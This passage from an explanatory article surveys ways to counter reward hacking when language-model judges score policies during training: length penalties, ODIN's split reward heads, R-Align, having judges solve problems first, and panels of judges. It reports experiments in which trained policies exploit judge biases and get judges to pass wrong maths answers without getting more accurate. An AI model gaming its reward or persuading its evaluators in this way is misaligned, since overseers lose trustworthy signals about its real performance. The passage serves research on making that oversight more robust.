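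A developer could instead subtract the estimated bonus for each response's features from its score, but training would require a much more accurate estimate than ranking does. Suppose the true bonus for a summary is 1 point and the estimate is 0.8. The remaining 0.2 changes the gap between X and Y by only 0.008 points. In training, if X's responses are otherwise equally good, the same 0.2 raises its summary rate from 48% to 67% at the optimum with β = 0.25, and to 87% with β = 0.1. An estimate of 1.2 would make summaries rarer.

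Training can also push a policy's responses outside the range used to fit the correction. In the AlpacaEval regression, the tanh function is nearly flat beyond two standard deviations, so an answer four standard deviations longer than the baseline's gets almost the same correction as one two standard deviations longer. If the judge's preference for length keeps growing beyond that point, the policy can still increase its reward by writing longer answers.

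Such lengths are plausible. The 20 systems that Dubois and colleagues list individually averaged between 478 and 2,616 characters per answer. A different 2026 paper called *Judging the Judges*, from researchers at UC Berkeley, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with several judges. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the trained policy averaged 4,742 characters, up from 1,610, and 97% of its responses reached 4,000. The prompts differ from AlpacaEval's, so the comparison is rough.

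A policy can also learn a feature that the correction doesn't include. Coefficients for length and headings would not have penalised the invented platform rules in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The maintainers of a leaderboard can add a feature and recalculate old scores, but a developer who adds one after training has to train the policy again.

### Separating length from quality in the reward model

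Another approach is to change the judge itself before training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. The sum of the two learns to predict human preferences in the usual way, while a second objective minimises

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

This reaches its minimum of −1 when r_Q is uncorrelated with length and r_L is perfectly correlated with it. The developer then discards r_L and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

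To test this, Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared the best results at each response length. Policies trained on r_Q did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each word also helped, but less. The relationship between length and reward changes during training, so a fixed penalty that is right at the start may not stay right.

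The quality output can still be biased when the correlation is zero, however. *ODIN* calculates the correlation over a batch of responses to many prompts. The quality output could still give higher scores to longer responses to the same prompt if it also gave lower scores on prompts that need long answers. The correlation could also change once the policy writes unfamiliar responses. And if longer responses in the training data really were better, removing the correlation would remove part of q.

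Still, a simple length penalty can work well. In the Berkeley experiments, adding such a penalty to the reward from GPT-4o-mini reduced the share of responses that reached 4,000 characters from 42.9% to 0.2%. The policy's score on a set of medical questions rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. The penalty corrects only for length, and GPT-4o-mini also scored the test, so the result doesn't rule out other biases.

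### Training the judge on its reasons

Developers can use R-Align without naming the biased feature in advance. Lai and colleagues proposed it after comparing two judges that had similar accuracy but trained very different policies. Ordinary training gives a judge 1 point for choosing the better response and 0 otherwise. R-Align gives the point only if a second model also finds that the judge's explanation matches a reference explanation written by Gemini 3 Pro.

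The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. The last three columns give the share of correct verdicts that rested on the wrong reasons.

| Training of the judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Reward for the verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

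R-Align improved the judge's accuracy and its reasons. Lai and colleagues report that policies trained with the resulting judges improved in general conversation, science, coding and instruction following. But more than a quarter of the correct verdicts on two of the benchmarks still had the wrong reasons. The tests also used Gemini's explanations as the standard, so the judge could pick up a bias in Gemini's reasoning without it appearing in the table.

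### Making the judge answer first

When a question has one correct answer, a judge can solve it before assessing the response. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies judges that mark school maths answers without an answer key. Qwen3-4B was both policy and judge. To leave room for errors, Zhou had the policy answer without working through the problem, so only 21% of its answers were right. Training then raised the share of answers that the judge passed from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

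Zhou gave the judge different instructions and measured how many of the trained policy's wrong answers it passed.

| Instructions to the judge | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|
| Assess the answer shown | 90.6% |
| Recompute, and reject if uncertain | 71.9% |
| Write your own answer first, then compare | 1.2% |
| Solve the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% |

The middle two rows come from a smaller test of 128 questions, but the difference between them is very large. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases. It could solve about 93% of the problems on its own, so its mistakes usually came from the answer shown influencing its calculation.

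If the judge solves each problem independently and passes only answers that exactly match its own, it will pass a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. The false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the judge's error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here.

Zhou also used the version in the last row as a training reward. Over three runs, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflated scores, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed about the same. Even a reward based on the true answers raised accuracy by only about 3 points in this short training.

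Answering first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having judges choose among 16 programs and measuring the gap between the share of chosen programs that the judge passed and the share that worked. Answering first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion. The method also needs an answer that the judge can compare exactly, so it doesn't yet apply to essays or advice. If the policy and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, training could still reinforce them.

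### Panels of judges

Developers can also average the scores of several judges. Suppose judge k's bias towards a feature is s + uₖ, where s is the part that all the judges share and uₖ is specific to that judge. With K judges, the average bias is

s + (u₁ + … + u_K) / K

If the judges' individual biases are independent and average zero, the standard deviation of their contribution to the panel's average score is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of judges. Adding judges does not reduce the bias they share.

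Soumik's edited pairs show both a bias that varies between judges and one that they share. When one response was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini judges preferred the longer one, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The five bias scores ranged from −0.12 to +0.44 and averaged 0.18, so averaging the judges' scores partly cancels the preference for length. But all five judges favoured markdown, with an average bias score of 0.53. Checking whether the judges agree would not reveal this shared bias, but edited pairs do because each judge compares two versions of the same content.

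A plain average also mixes good judges with worse ones. In the Berkeley experiments, a policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.296 on medical questions, and one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.338. Training on the average of the two judges' scores gave 0.307. The researchers then excluded responses on which the judges strongly disagreed, setting the reward for each to the group mean so that its advantage was zero. This affected only about 5% of responses, but raised the score to 0.347.

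The best panel reached 0.364 by also giving more weight to the more confident judge. It included GPT-4o-mini, which also scored the medical test, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. On a science exam with an answer key, the best panel scored 41.2% and the best single judge scored 40.6%. Excluding disagreements can't remove a bias that all the judges share, because overrating the same feature doesn't make them disagree.

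Requiring unanimous approval doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou had judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families grade answers from a policy trained against the Qwen judge alone. In one run, 55% of the policy's wrong answers passed all three judges, and the average over three runs was 65%. When Zhou trained a policy to satisfy the whole panel, the share of its wrong answers that passed all three judges rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge not used in training passed 56% of the wrong answers beforehand and 85% afterwards.
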